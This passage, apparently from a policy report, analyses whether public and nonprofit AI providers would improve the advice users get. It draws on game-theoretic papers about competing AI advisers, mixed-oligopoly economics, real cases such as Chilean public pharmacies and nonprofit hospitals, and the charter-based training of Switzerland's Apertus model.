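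Evidence could settle much of this argument. Those who trust competition would have a weaker case if adding one provider with a different objective clearly improved the advice people get, an effect that Collina and colleagues analyse formally. That effect depends on whether public and nonprofit builders produce models that behave differently, or whether seeking approval makes all models alike. Thierer's fears about politics, and the history of OpenAI and Anthropic, make it uncertain how long a founding purpose lasts. Lockwood and Nighohossian would be right about the practical obstacles if public and nonprofit builders could not pay for competitive models or keep them running. Even a good, affordable model would do little for the woman with the slow laptop if she and most other people never used it.

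## Would one provider with a different objective improve what users get?

Supporters of public and nonprofit assistants hope that a good one would push companies to give everyone better advice. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, first posted in September 2025, Collina and colleagues worked out when competition can do this. They extended the theory in February 2026 to markets with many kinds of users. Their results depend on what each provider wants users to do, what it knows, and whether users can tell good advice from bad, but not on who owns the provider.

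### How opposing biases can cancel

In the theory, a user chooses an action *a*, such as buying a laptop or keeping the old one. The best choice depends on facts *y* that she does not know, such as whether the old laptop accepts more memory. Her result is a score *u*(*a*, *y*) between 0 and 1, and *U*₁(*a*, *y*) to *U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) are the gains to each of the *k* providers. The market alignment condition holds with error ε if there are non-negative weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, adding up to 1, and a constant *c* such that, for every action and every set of facts,

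−ε ≤ *w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*) ≤ ε

If ε is zero, the mix of providers' objectives differs from the user's interests only by the constant. She does not need to know the weights, which matter only for the proof.

Collina and colleagues then describe a game in three stages. First, each provider decides how its model will respond in any conversation, as a company does when it trains and releases a model. The user then compares the models, perhaps over a trial period, and picks the one that gives her the best results on average. Finally, she consults only that model and then acts. Every provider gains or loses from what she does, including the ones she rejected. A drug company, for example, profits from a prescription for its drug whichever assistant suggested it.

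The market is in equilibrium when no provider could gain by changing its own model while the others stay the same. Let *P* be the average score the user would get from a perfectly aligned provider with the same information as the others, and let *V* be her average score in equilibrium. Collina and colleagues prove that *V* is at least *P* − 2ε in every equilibrium:

1. Suppose that *V* is lower than *P* − 2ε. Any provider could then release the model that a perfectly aligned provider would choose, and the user would pick it.
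2. Because the market is in equilibrium, no provider would gain by doing so. Each provider's gain with the aligned model is therefore no higher than its gain now.
3. The same goes for the weighted mix of their gains, since none of the weights is negative.
4. The mix stays within ε of the user's score, apart from the constant *c*. With the aligned model, it is therefore at least *P* − *c* − ε. At present, it is at most *V* − *c* + ε.
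5. So *P* − *c* − ε is no higher than *V* − *c* + ε, which means that *V* is at least *P* − 2ε. This contradicts the first step.

For example, if a perfectly aligned provider would give her 0.9 and ε is 0.05, she gets at least 0.8. For the doctor whose AI models belong to rival drug companies, ε is zero because the biases cancel. If the doctor were getting poor advice, the companies would together gain less than from good advice, so at least one could do better by offering good advice.

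For opposing biases to help users much, the companies have to react to one another, as Collina and colleagues show with a courtroom example. A judge knows that a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. A prosecutor always wants a conviction, a defence lawyer always wants an acquittal, and the sum of their objectives equals the judge's. If each lawyer ignores the other when planning, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reveals just enough to get all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones acquitted. The judge is then right two-thirds of the time, which is no better than convicting everyone. Large AI companies might similarly ignore a small public rival, and opposing biases would then do users little good.

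The theory also covers a user who consults every assistant before deciding. The same floor of *P* − 2ε applies if a perfectly aligned provider could lead her to the best choice. In another version, she favours better options but doesn't always choose the best one. This adds further losses, one of which is at most ln(*n*)/λ, where *n* is the number of options and λ measures how sharply she distinguishes between them. With two options and a λ of 10, that limit is about 0.07.

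### When every provider wants a sale

The condition fails if all the providers are biased in the same direction. The following invented example, which is from neither paper, shows how much this can harm a user.

A woman needs a product with probability 0.3. She scores 1 if she buys it when she needs it or goes without when she doesn't, and 0 otherwise. Without advice, she would never buy it and would be right 70% of the time. Several providers know whether she needs it, and each gains whenever she buys it, no matter who sells it to her.

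If 30 of 100 women in her position need the product, a provider can recommend it to those 30 and to 30 of the others. A recommendation is then right half the time, which is just enough for the women to follow it. Twice as many women buy the product as need it, and 70 of the 100 make the right choice, the same number as with no advice.

A rival provider could win these users by recommending fewer needless purchases, but doing so would reduce its income because it already gains from everything they buy. No provider therefore has a reason to improve, however many there are.

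This is the worst equilibrium, and there are better ones. If two providers both tell the truth, neither can mislead the woman on its own, because she would use the other. The theory does not predict which equilibrium a market will reach, so a guarantee has to hold in the worst one.

The formula also guarantees her nothing in this example. A mix of the providers' objectives has the same value whether or not she needs what she buys, while her own score is 1 if she needs it and 0 if she doesn't. The mix must therefore differ from her score by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases, so ε is 0.5 and the guaranteed floor is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, which is below the 0.7 she can get without any help.

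### What an aligned entrant adds

Now one more provider joins, and its objective is the woman's own score. It is less well informed than the others and gives the right advice 80% of the time, whether or not she needs the product. She can score 0.8 by following its advice, so she will not accept less from any other provider.

The other providers can still keep her by cutting their needless recommendations from 30 per 100 users to 20, which matches the entrant's score of 0.8. She then buys 50% of the time, compared with 38% if she followed the entrant's advice, so the other providers gain by matching the entrant's score. The entrant may improve everyone's advice and still end up with no users, so its market share would be a poor measure of its effect.

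An entrant that is right 70% of the time or less adds nothing, because she can do as well by never buying. If the existing providers already gave her 0.9, one that is right 80% of the time would also add nothing. A public model that lags behind the best commercial ones could therefore improve advice about purchases, where bias may harm users more than the gap in ability does, but have no effect on difficult programming work.

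*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version of this result. Only a subset of the providers has to satisfy the market alignment condition, and the others can have any objectives. This weaker requirement limits the benchmark to information that all members of the subset have, because the proof requires that any of them could offer the same good advice. If one member knows laptop prices and repair options while another knows only prices, the guarantee is based on what a perfectly aligned provider could do with prices alone.

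The subset can be a single aligned entrant. Its objective alone matches the user's, so ε is zero, and the information the subset "shares" is everything the entrant knows. Every equilibrium gives the user at least what the entrant could deliver. If she were getting less, the entrant could offer her its best advice, she would switch, and the entrant would do better by its own objective.

Real entrants would be only roughly aligned with users' interests, and the guarantee shrinks quickly as they depart from them. If the entrant's objective differs from the woman's by an ε of 0.05, the guarantee falls by 0.1, so an entrant that could deliver 0.8 guarantees only 0.7, which she already had. A public body that goes easy on its ministry, or a cooperative that favours its members' trade, may still guarantee something on most questions but nothing where its own interests are at stake.

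An entrant's ignorance can also be a problem when its role is to balance other providers' biases. If the condition holds only for a subset that includes the entrant and two well-informed companies, the entrant's own information limits how good the benchmark can be, however much the companies know.

### A rival that is merely different

The entrant can help users even if it doesn't mean to. In the invented example, suppose it knows whether the woman needs the product and gains whenever she does not buy, perhaps because it belongs to a firm that earns its money from keeping old machines running. Competition from this entrant forces providers to tell her the truth.

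With truthful advice, she would buy 30% of the time. If she now buys more often than that, the entrant gains by offering her the truth. If she buys less often, one of the sellers gains by offering it. If she buys exactly 30% of the time but sometimes makes the wrong choice, the entrant can win her and reduce sales by offering advice with slightly fewer mistakes, all of them missed purchases. So as long as she makes any mistakes, the entrant or a seller has a reason to change its advice.

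The market alignment condition still fails here. The providers' gains depend only on whether she buys, so no mix of those gains can reflect whether she needed to, and ε remains 0.5. The condition is therefore sufficient for good advice but not necessary.

The entrant's knowledge still matters. With the same 80% accuracy, the opposed entrant would raise the floor to 0.8, as the aligned one did. Collina and colleagues also cite a related theorem by Ravindran and Cui, in which persuaders with exactly opposed aims reveal everything. The theorem applies only if the listener has a different best action for every possible state of the world. The invented example meets that requirement, but real purchases often don't, because they involve dozens of relevant facts and only a few choices.

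An opposed rival also helps only on questions where its interests conflict with the first provider's. The repair firm would counter a bias towards new laptops, but it might have no reason to correct bad advice about insurance, and its own assistant could discourage a purchase that the user needs. She would have to find a different rival for each kind of question. A provider aligned with her interests would be useful for all of them, which is the better argument for a provider with a broad public purpose.

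### Companies that gain only from their own users

So far, every seller has gained from a purchase regardless of whose advice led to it. If a provider instead earns a commission only when the woman buys on its own advice, two identical profit-seeking companies are enough to remove the bias.

If two providers each recommend 30 needless purchases per 100 users, the one a user rejects earns nothing. It can win her by recommending 29, the other can win her back with 28, and so on until neither recommends any. This works like a price war, except that the companies compete with better advice instead of lower prices. The winner still earns its commission on the purchases she needs.

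| Providers in the invented example | How often she buys in the worst equilibrium | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.7 |
| Any number of sellers that gain from every purchase | 60% | 0.7 |
| The same sellers and an aligned entrant, right 70% of the time | 60% | 0.7 |
| The same sellers and an aligned entrant, right 80% of the time | 50% | 0.8 |
| The same sellers and a fully informed entrant that gains when she does not buy | 30% | 1.0 |
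| Two sellers that gain only from their own users' purchases | 30% | 1.0 |

Retailers' commissions resemble the last row, since a shop pays only the assistant that made the sale. A shared profit motive therefore does not by itself show that competition will fail. The case for new kinds of owner depends on at least one further problem.

One such problem is that competing firms can benefit from the same outcome. Drug companies can when their products treat the same illness, and a company that runs an online marketplace can profit from sales that begin with another firm's assistant. Common shareholders, such as the fund that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed, could also create this problem, because they would collect part of the commission whichever assistant the woman used. In these cases, a provider without that shared interest changes what the others can get away with.

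Switching costs are another problem. Suppose the woman would lose the equivalent of 0.1 points by leaving an assistant, perhaps because she would give up years of saved conversations. Her current provider can then keep her with a score of 0.9 even if a rival offers 1, and an aligned entrant at 0.8 could not win her from a company that gives her 0.7. A provider with no interest in extra sales would not exploit her reluctance to leave, but that protects only the people who already use it.

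The hardest problem is a fault that users cannot detect, such as the missing memory upgrade. Both the 2ε guarantee and the price war depend on users being able to work out which assistant serves them best.

When users cannot tell which provider serves them better, a new provider puts little pressure on companies. It can still help people who choose it because they trust its owner, which is the contract-failure argument for nonprofits. It can also help after an independent tester has shown users the difference.

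### Users who want different things

The first paper models only one user, or many users with identical interests. In the second, Collina and colleagues consider users whose interests differ, so it matters whether a provider can treat them differently. An assistant that remembers each account holder can give each one different advice. An open-weight model is the same file for everybody, and anonymous access to a company's model works in much the same way.

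With personalised models, every equilibrium gives every user close to what a perfectly aligned provider could deliver with the shared information, if a "weak" condition holds. Each provider's gain must be a sum of separate amounts, one for each user's action, and each user's interests must be a weighted sum, with no negative weights, of the amounts that relate to her. If one user were getting poor advice, some provider could then gain by improving its offer to her without changing anything for the others.

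When all users get the same model, the market can fail even if the weak condition holds perfectly. The paper's abstract example can be retold as an election. Two voters share a polling station, which could be any of 20. Each voter scores 1 for going to the right station and 0.1 for staying at home. Two campaigns know the location and run public assistants. Each campaign gains 1/3 if its own supporter finds the station and 2/3 if the other side's supporter stays at home.

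If neither assistant reveals the location, a voter who guesses has a 1 in 20 chance of being right. Her expected payoff from guessing is 0.05, so she stays at home and gets 0.1. Each campaign gets 2/3 because the other side's supporter has not voted. A campaign that published the location would help both voters and get only 1/3. Both campaigns therefore stay silent, and each voter gets 0.1 instead of 1. With personal accounts, each campaign could tell only its own supporter, and both supporters would vote.

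A "strong" condition prevents this. Each provider's gain must be a weighted sum of users' interests with no negative weights, so that no provider gains when a user does badly, and every user's interests must have positive weight for at least one provider. If the providers can also disclose everything they know, even a market of models that treat all users alike serves each user well. Full disclosure cannot hurt a user who makes good use of it, so a provider that gains from users' success will choose it. Where full disclosure is impractical, a provider can often do nearly as well by first asking what kind of user it is serving.

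A public body with a mandate to serve all residents comes close to meeting the strong condition if it follows that mandate. A cooperative that is concerned only with its members leaves out everyone else, though another provider might serve them. The difference matters especially for public builders who release open weights, because they cannot rely on the weaker condition unless libraries and other hosts adapt the model for their own users.

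Personalisation can harm users, because a company that knows a user well can exploit her more precisely. Earlier research found this with a single adviser who could send each person a private message. Collina and colleagues argue that competition reverses the effect. They compare it with Thisse and Vives (1988), where firms that set a separate price for each customer compete so hard for each one that prices fall. The comparison works only if the user can see what several providers would offer her, which is less likely when one assistant holds her whole history.

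New users can also make a market that worked well work worse. In another of the paper's examples, a single provider tells its only user everything, and she scores 1. Then a second user arrives, and the provider would prefer that this user do nothing. Since both users see the same model, the provider stops giving useful information and the first user's score falls to 2/3. A welfare office that wanted to discourage one group of claimants could similarly make a public assistant vague for everybody. In the personalised version, the original users keep their guarantee.

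### Whether providers can commit to good advice

All these results assume that a provider fixes its model's behaviour before the user chooses. Collina and colleagues consider this realistic because training is expensive and a model's weights stay the same after release. But a company can rewrite its model's instructions or replace the model overnight, so a user who compared assistants in March may get different advice in April.

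*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that AI advisers usually cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can check. It uses an older theory of "cheap talk", in which the adviser sees the facts and then says whatever suits it. Suppose the right amount for a user to spend could be anything from 0 to 1, and the adviser wants her to spend slightly more. If it wants her to spend 0.01 too much, it can credibly tell her only which of seven ranges the right amount falls in. The number of ranges drops to four if it wants her to spend 0.04 too much, and to two at 0.12. Even a small bias loses much of the detail, because she expects exaggeration and discounts anything more precise.

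An adviser with no bias can pass on everything it knows. A new provider whose goals match its users' therefore depends much less on commitment than a group of companies whose biases are supposed to cancel out. Open weights also help with commitment, because the original company cannot alter the copies that others run.

Users might also make commitments. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) studies competing advisers who each have incomplete information. It proves that the person they advise can commit to a partly random rule for acting on their advice that creates an equilibrium in which the advisers tell the truth and the person gets the best possible result. A city that buys AI services could perhaps adopt such a rule, but it is hard to imagine a shopper doing so.

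Other theorists are cautious about general claims. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calls broad statements about markets with several advisers "delicate" and studies what a user can get from a single misaligned adviser. Collina and colleagues describe their own analysis as "highly stylized". Equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games, and they assume a user who draws the correct conclusion from everything she hears. Actual companies and users may never get near the outcomes the theorems describe.

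### How an extra model can make users worse off

Guaranteeing users a minimum does not necessarily improve what they get. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which adding a model lowers users' average score. Its market has an extra layer of platforms, which choose which developers' models to offer, and users choose only between platforms.

In a simple example, two platforms serve two equally large groups of users. One model scores 0.90 for the first group and 0.35 for the second, while another scores 0.85 and 0.80. The platforms choose different models, each group uses the one that suits it better, and the average score is 0.85. When a third model that is good for users in general appears, both platforms switch to it. Some users lose a model that suited them better, and the average falls to 0.84.

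The loss is small, and Wei and colleagues constructed the example to show only that such a loss is possible. They also cite a study by Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025) in which additional models reduced users' welfare. The theory of the aligned entrant does not rule this out, because it guarantees users at least what the entrant can deliver, and some users may have had something better before.

How much a public model widens users' choice depends largely on how it reaches them. A public assistant with its own website adds a choice as long as the existing assistants remain. A model that governments supply free to other companies could displace several specialised models at once, especially if it were good enough for most users and cheaper to run. Public builders who want to widen choice therefore have a reason to offer a service directly or to support models for groups that general models serve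 badly.

### Tests with simulated providers and opinion polls

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of imperfect models can match a user's interests better than any single model. In one test, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset as an ordinary person with common sense, and used these scores to represent the user's interests. GPT-4.1 then reworded the instructions in 100 ways, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the scenarios again under each version. Each set of scores represented one provider.

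The best weighted mix of the 100 providers had about 52% less error than the best single provider. In a second test, which used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset and took the average ratings of real viewers to represent the user, the reduction was about 75%. A plain average did worse than the best single provider on the film ratings, so the weights mattered. The best mixes used only about 18 of the 100 providers for ETHICS and 26 for MovieLens.

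These tests suit the theory very well, because one model simulated all 100 providers from nearly the same instructions. Many of their errors were probably random, and random errors tend to cancel. Collina and colleagues repeated the tests with more varied providers, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst and fans of different kinds of film, and got similar results. But none of the simulated providers earned anything from a user's choice, so the tests did not include a shared commercial bias.

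Even if providers' errors are random, it may take many providers for them to cancel out. The first paper includes a formula for how many independent, well-intentioned providers are enough. With two possible actions, two possible states of the world and an ε of 0.1, it gives 254 providers for 95% confidence. Fewer might be enough in practice, but 254 is more than five times the number of language model developers in the OECD's count, and their errors are unlikely to be independent.

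Collina and colleagues also simulated the competition, with up to six providers and small tables of invented or film-based preferences. The user's score in the worst equilibrium never fell below the predicted minimum, though it sometimes equaled it. In most cases, adding a second provider clearly improved the score. These results confirm that the mathematics works in small markets, but the simulated user could measure every provider's advice perfectly.

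Both papers also used real opinions, from a dataset that combines American polls by the Pew Research Center with answers from language models. In the first paper, mixes of up to nine models matched individual respondents better than the best single model did. In the second, Collina and colleagues treated demographic groups as the users and the language models as the providers. Mixes again matched better as the number of models grew, although some groups remained harder to match. Among political groups, people who described themselves as very conservative were the hardest to match.

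The second paper's most striking result is how much adding models improved coverage, the weight that at least one provider gives to each group. Under the strong condition, a group's possible loss is 2ε divided by that weight. With a single model, this division multiplied the possible loss for the worst-covered political group by between about 7 and more than 10,000, depending on the model. Adding one or two models cut this multiplier by orders of magnitude because different models represented different groups. The more numerous religious groups needed four or five models before the multiplier settled.

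This multiplier improved, but ε itself was about 30% to 40% larger for the strong condition than for the weak one. Even the best single model's multiplier of 7 is high, because with an ε of 0.05 it would allow a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also measured average error, while the theorems require a limit on the worst error, which can be much larger.

The polls date from 2017 and 2021, and the models' answers come from a dataset published in 2023. A model that predicts how a group answers a survey may still give that group poor advice. Neither paper tested a public or nonprofit entrant as such, so it is unclear whether one's objective would differ enough, particularly if real models resemble one another regardless of who builds them.

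## What public and nonprofit rivals have done in other industries

Governments and charities have long run hospitals, banks, broadcasters and pharmacies in competition with private companies. Economists call such a market a mixed oligopoly if it has only a few firms and at least one pursues something other than profit. In their models, a public firm can help or harm a market, depending on how many rivals it has and what customers can see. Studies of real markets have also found both benefits and harms.

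### Lower prices at a higher cost

De Fraja and Delbono (1989), in *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly*, modelled a public firm competing with several private ones. The private firms maximise profit, while the public firm maximises total welfare, meaning consumers' gains plus all firms' profits. In the best-known version, all firms sell the same product and have the same costs, and each additional unit costs more to make than the last.

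Companies with few competitors produce less than they could, which keeps the price high. A public firm in such a market keeps producing until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for, which brings the price down. But the private firms respond by cutting their own output, so the public firm ends up making units that its rivals could have made more cheaply.

In an invented example, the price is 42 minus the industry's total output, and making *q* units costs *q*²/2 plus any fixed cost.

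| | Three private firms | Four private firms | Three private firms and a public one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of each private firm | 8.4 | 7 | 6 |
| Output of the public firm | – | – | 12 |
| Price | 16.8 | 14 | 12 |
| Consumers' gain | 317.5 | 392 | 450 |
| Firms' profits, before fixed costs | 317.5 | 294 | 234 |
| Total welfare, before fixed costs | 635 | 686 | 684 |

If the government takes over one of four private firms, the price falls from 14 to 12. Consumers gain 58, but the firms lose 60. The public firm's last unit costs about 12 to make, though a private firm could make it for about 6. With fewer private rivals, there is more underproduction to correct, so the takeover raises total welfare by 13 if there is one rival and by 2 if there are two. De Fraja and Delbono conclude that once there are enough firms, a public firm that aims to maximise welfare should act as if its aim were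 to maximise profit.

Anyone who cares mainly about users may accept this loss, since it comes out of the firms' profits. De Donder's survey of the field, *L'entreprise publique en concurrence* (2005), points out that consumers gain from the public firm however many rivals it has.

Most supporters of public AI also want to add a provider rather than take one over. In the example, adding a public firm to three private ones raises total welfare from 635 to 684, so adding the firm is worthwhile if its fixed costs are below 49. De Donder describes a related model in which taking over an existing firm is always better than founding a new one, because a new firm must pay the fixed costs again.

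The results also depend on the assumptions about costs. Poyago-Theotoky (2024), in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, considers a public firm whose unit cost is constant but higher than its private rival's. The price then settles at the public firm's unit cost, so the private firm makes a profit but can't charge more. Even an inefficient public provider can therefore limit private prices in the way supporters of public AI hope, provided it can serve everyone who comes to it.

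Tasnádi and Virág (2023), in *Competing against a socially concerned firm when capacities are limited*, show that if a partly public firm can't serve everyone, its low prices may lead its private rival to raise prices. One explanation is that the cheap service soon fills up, and the rival can then charge the remaining customers more.

### Where a public firm places its product

Some users want an AI assistant that gives one-line answers, and others want one that gives every detail. *Mixed oligopoly with differentiated products* (Cremer, Marchand and Thisse, 1991) studies a market of this kind. Applied to AI assistants, its model spreads users' tastes evenly along a line from 0 (very brief) to 1 (very detailed). Each firm picks a position on the line and then a price. Users choose the product with the lowest sum of price and mismatch, where mismatch is the square of the distance between what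 they want and what they get.

Two profit-seeking firms settle at 0 and 1, the ends of the line, because they compete less on price when they are far apart. If one of them is public, it charges the same price as its rival, so that everyone uses the closer product. It also moves to 1/4, and the private firm moves to 3/4. These are the best possible positions for users as a whole. The average mismatch falls by three-quarters, from 1/12 to 1/48, and the price halves.

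With three firms, making the middle one public does harm. A private firm in the middle would undercut its neighbours if they moved closer, which keeps them at 1/8 and 7/8. A public firm matches their prices instead, so they can move in to 1/4 and 3/4 to win more customers without risking a price war. Users at the two ends then get products that suit them badly. Solving the model's equations for this case gives an average mismatch about 14% higher than with three private firms, while the two private firms earn about 28% more.

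*Notes on "Mixed Oligopoly with Differentiated Products"* (2007), a Chinese-language summary of the paper, reports that one public firm also lowers welfare when there are four or five firms, but raises it when there are two, or six or more. De Donder adds that with more than three firms, the results improve as the public firm moves towards one end of the line. This gives some support for public builders serving a neglected group, such as speakers of a minority language, instead of making another general assistant.

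The model's exact numbers deserve little weight because they depend on its assumptions. *Mixed duopoly in a Hotelling framework with cubic transportation costs* changes one assumption, so that mismatch grows with the cube of the distance, and finds that even the two-firm market no longer reaches the best positions. The more robust finding is that private firms may respond to a public rival by changing their products as well as their prices.

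### When part of the quality is hidden

In both of these models, customers know what they are buying. Besley and Malcomson (2018), in *Competition in public service provision*, drop that assumption. In their model, users can see some kinds of quality before they choose a provider, such as a clean hospital, but not others, such as careful aftercare. The government pays every provider a fixed amount per user. A company spends nothing on hidden quality, because users can't see it and so it doesn't attract them. A nonprofit cares about both kinds, though it may value them differently than its users do.

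Suppose each provider receives 50 per user, and that each kind of quality, visible or hidden, costs the square of the number of units provided. A company can offer at most 7.1 units, all of them visible. A nonprofit with the same costs can offer 5 of each, or 10 in total, because the first few units of each kind cost less than later ones. But if the nonprofit has no competitors and overvalues hidden quality, it might provide 7 hidden units and only 1 visible one. To match that total of 8, a company would need costs at least 22% lower than the nonprofit's.

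Besley and Malcomson mostly study companies that enter a nonprofit's market, as happens with schools and hospitals, but in AI the companies are already in the market. In the example, a nonprofit could enter the company's market with costs up to twice the company's, because it could offer 7.1 units by splitting its spending between the two kinds of quality.

In the model, entry always helps the users who are willing to switch. Those who stay with the existing provider get what they had before, because it no longer tries to keep the others and has no reason to improve. This weakens the case that a public assistant would help people who never use it. However, if the existing provider has to set its visible quality before a possible rival decides whether to enter, the threat of entry alone can lead it to treat everyone better.

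Users in the model know which provider is a nonprofit, and they expect no hidden quality from a company. But the woman with the slow laptop may trust her free assistant to mention everything relevant. Besley and Malcomson warn that their results fail when people misjudge their own interests. In an earlier version, *Choice and Competition in Public Service Provision* (Besley and Malcomson, 2016), they give the example of patients who care more about easy visits from relatives than about a small reduction in wound infections, so that competition rewards the hospital with the better car park.

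### Public pharmacies in Chile

From 2015, many Chilean municipalities opened their own pharmacies, creating one of the closest real tests of a public option. *The Economics of the Public Option* (Atal, Cuesta and colleagues, 2024) used the staggered openings to measure their effects on each local market. The public pharmacies sold the same drugs at about a third of the private price, partly because they paid their suppliers less, but they were less convenient.

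Private pharmacies responded by raising their prices, because the customers who cared most about price had left and those who remained were willing to pay more. The remaining customers were therefore worse off, although those who switched to public pharmacies gained. The researchers estimated that public pharmacies throughout the country would cut consumers' yearly spending on drugs by 1.6%, a modest saving given how much less the public pharmacies charged.

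The same could happen with AI assistants. If the people who most dislike advertising moved to a public assistant, the companies would be left with users who mind ads less, and could show them more.

### Nursing homes and hospitals

Nursing homes offer a more hopeful example. In *Competitive spillovers across non-profit and for-profit nursing homes*, Grabowski and Hirth (2003) found that in American nursing home markets, a larger nonprofit share improved quality in for-profit homes and in the market as a whole. Nonprofits may choose to open in places where care is already good, so the researchers used a statistical method designed to remove that effect.

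Their explanation is that families who can't judge a home's quality choose a nonprofit because they trust it, which leaves the for-profit homes with families who can judge and have to be satisfied. In Chile, the most demanding customers left the private firms and those who stayed paid more, whereas in nursing homes the least informed families left and the for-profit homes improved. The effect of a nonprofit assistant on its rivals may similarly depend on whether it attracts the users who are best or worst at spotting bad advice.

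The evidence on hospitals is mixed. Devereaux, Choi and colleagues (2002) combined studies covering 38 million US patients and found that the risk of death was about 2% higher in private for-profit hospitals than in private nonprofit ones. Besley and Malcomson cite a later overview that reached a similar conclusion, despite concerns about the quality of the research. But the hospitals in these studies treat different patients, and statistical adjustment may not fully account for this.

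Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, had a better test of motives, because California began in the early 1990s to give extra money to hospitals that treated a large share of poor patients. Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals pursued the money equally, by attracting the more profitable of these patients away from public hospitals, which suggests that the nonprofits were no more charitable. The nonprofits put much of the money into financial assets. Public hospitals responded differently, mainly because local governments cut their own contributions as the new money came in. Duggan found no sign that the programme had improved poor patients' health.

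A charity that ran an AI assistant might respond to a retailer's commission just as a company would, even though Hansmann argues that nonprofits have less reason to cheat.

For-profit companies can also influence their nonprofit rivals. Horwitz and Nichols (2009), in *Hospital ownership and medical services*, compared American hospitals in markets with different shares of for-profit ownership. Where for-profits were more common, nonprofits were more likely to offer profitable services and less likely to offer unprofitable ones. A nonprofit AI assistant that competes with advertising-funded companies could similarly come to resemble them.

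Such imitation isn't always harmful. *The Effects of Hospital Ownership on Medical Productivity* (Kessler and McClellan, 2002) followed elderly American heart attack patients from 1985 to 1996. In areas with for-profit hospitals, hospital spending was about 2.4% lower, and patients did about as well as elsewhere. The for-profit hospitals seem to have made the whole market more efficient.

### News, broadband and banks

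Public broadcasters are perhaps the closest older parallel to a public assistant, since both provide information that people can't easily check. In *Auntie Knows Best?*, Soroka, Andrew and colleagues (2013) used surveys from several countries to compare people who watched public and commercial television news. Those who watched public news generally knew more about current affairs, even when compared with viewers of similar backgrounds. But some broadcasters did much better than others, and the differences seemed related to their legal independence and share of public funding. The study did not test whether public news improved the commercial channels.

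City-owned internet networks have had both successes and failures. *Community-Owned Fiber Networks* (Talbot, Hessekiel and Kehl, 2017) compared prices in 27 American communities where a local network competed with private ones. The community network was cheaper over four years in 23 of them. Provo, Utah, borrowed about $39 million to build a fibre network called iProvo, which never earned enough to repay the debt. In 2013, the city sold it to Google for one dollar, and residents kept paying for the bonds.

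Comparisons between countries have been less conclusive. Poyago-Theotoky describes a 2002 study that estimated governments owned about 42% of the world's banking in 1995 and linked state ownership to slower economic growth. A 2012 study covering 1995 to 2007 linked state ownership to faster growth. Countries with many state banks differ from others in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of the banks.

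### Which lessons carry over to AI

The problem of hidden quality carries over most directly to AI, although hospitals are easier to judge in one respect. Researchers can count deaths afterwards, but nobody records the memory upgrades that assistants fail to mention. The improvement that Grabowski and Hirth found also requires some customers who can recognise good care, and few users of an AI assistant may be able to judge its quality unless independent testers inform them.

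High fixed costs also matter in AI, since a new public laboratory would repeat spending that companies have already done. Besley and Malcomson add that if a market can support only one provider, users are better off with a nonprofit, because a company without competitors would offer them as little as possible. That applies more to an assistant for a language with few speakers than to the crowded market for general chatbots.

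Unlike a hospital, an open-weight AI model can be copied, so a library can download one instead of building its own. Running the model still takes computing power, so when chips are scarce, a public service could face the rising costs in De Fraja and Delbono's economic model or the limited capacity in Tasnádi and Virág's.

AI models also become outdated much faster than the products in these studies. Chile's public pharmacies could compete for years by selling the same drugs as everyone else, and Provo's cables were still useful when Google took them over. These cases are therefore better evidence on whether a public provider can sell a standard product cheaply than on whether it can keep up when the product changes quickly.

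In Poyago-Theotoky's model of a patent race, the winner takes the whole reward and companies spend too much trying to win. Adding a public competitor leads every firm to spend less and raises welfare. This counts against the fear that another AI laboratory would speed up a dangerous race. But the result requires patents strong enough to prevent imitation, whereas AI companies quickly match one another's advances. The model also deals with wasted spending rather than safety.

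Finally, hospitals, pharmacies and nursing homes compete locally, while the largest AI companies sell much the same models around the world. A nursing home has to respond to a good nonprofit nearby, but a company with a billion users has little reason to retrain its model because one small country has launched a public assistant. But that country has less to lose from the fall in profits that troubled De Fraja and Delbono if foreigners own the private firms, because the foreign owners bear most of the loss while the country's own users benefit from lower prices.

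## Do models from public and nonprofit builders behave differently?

A new owner widens users' choice only if its model behaves differently in ways users need. The model could express different opinions, work better in a neglected language, or give different advice when somebody stands to earn money from the answer. A model can differ in one of these ways without differing in the others. For example, an assistant that speaks excellent Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages, could still give advice that favors whoever profits from it.

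Switzerland's Apertus is an unusually good test case because its builders published nearly everything about how they trained it. The public universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025.

### How Apertus got its values

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team turned a text predictor into an assistant. The model first learned to imitate about 4.2 million example answers. The team then scored competing answers to the same question and trained the model towards those with high scores.

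Most of the questions were technical or factual, and an existing reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) scored the answers to these. For the other 16%, a good answer depends partly on a person's moral or political commitments. The team wanted Swiss values to guide these answers, so it wrote the Swiss AI Charter. Some of its 11 articles, such as those on accuracy and preventing harm, would fit any company's guidelines. Others are more distinctive. Under the article on collective decisions, the AI should build consensus, prefer local solutions and encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts".

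The team applied the charter in four steps:

1. Five models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families answered each controversial question, sometimes in the role of an invented person and sometimes in a role based on the charter. Apertus added ten answers of its own.
2. One of the five, Qwen3-32B, received the full charter and rated every answer from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the articles. It then compared the five best answers in pairs.
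3. The team turned each rating into a rank among Apertus's own ten answers. An answer that did at least as well as eight of the ten earned a reward of 0.8.
4. Training made highly rewarded answers more likely.

This is a version of "Constitutional AI", a technique that the company Anthropic developed and uses, but with Swiss values.

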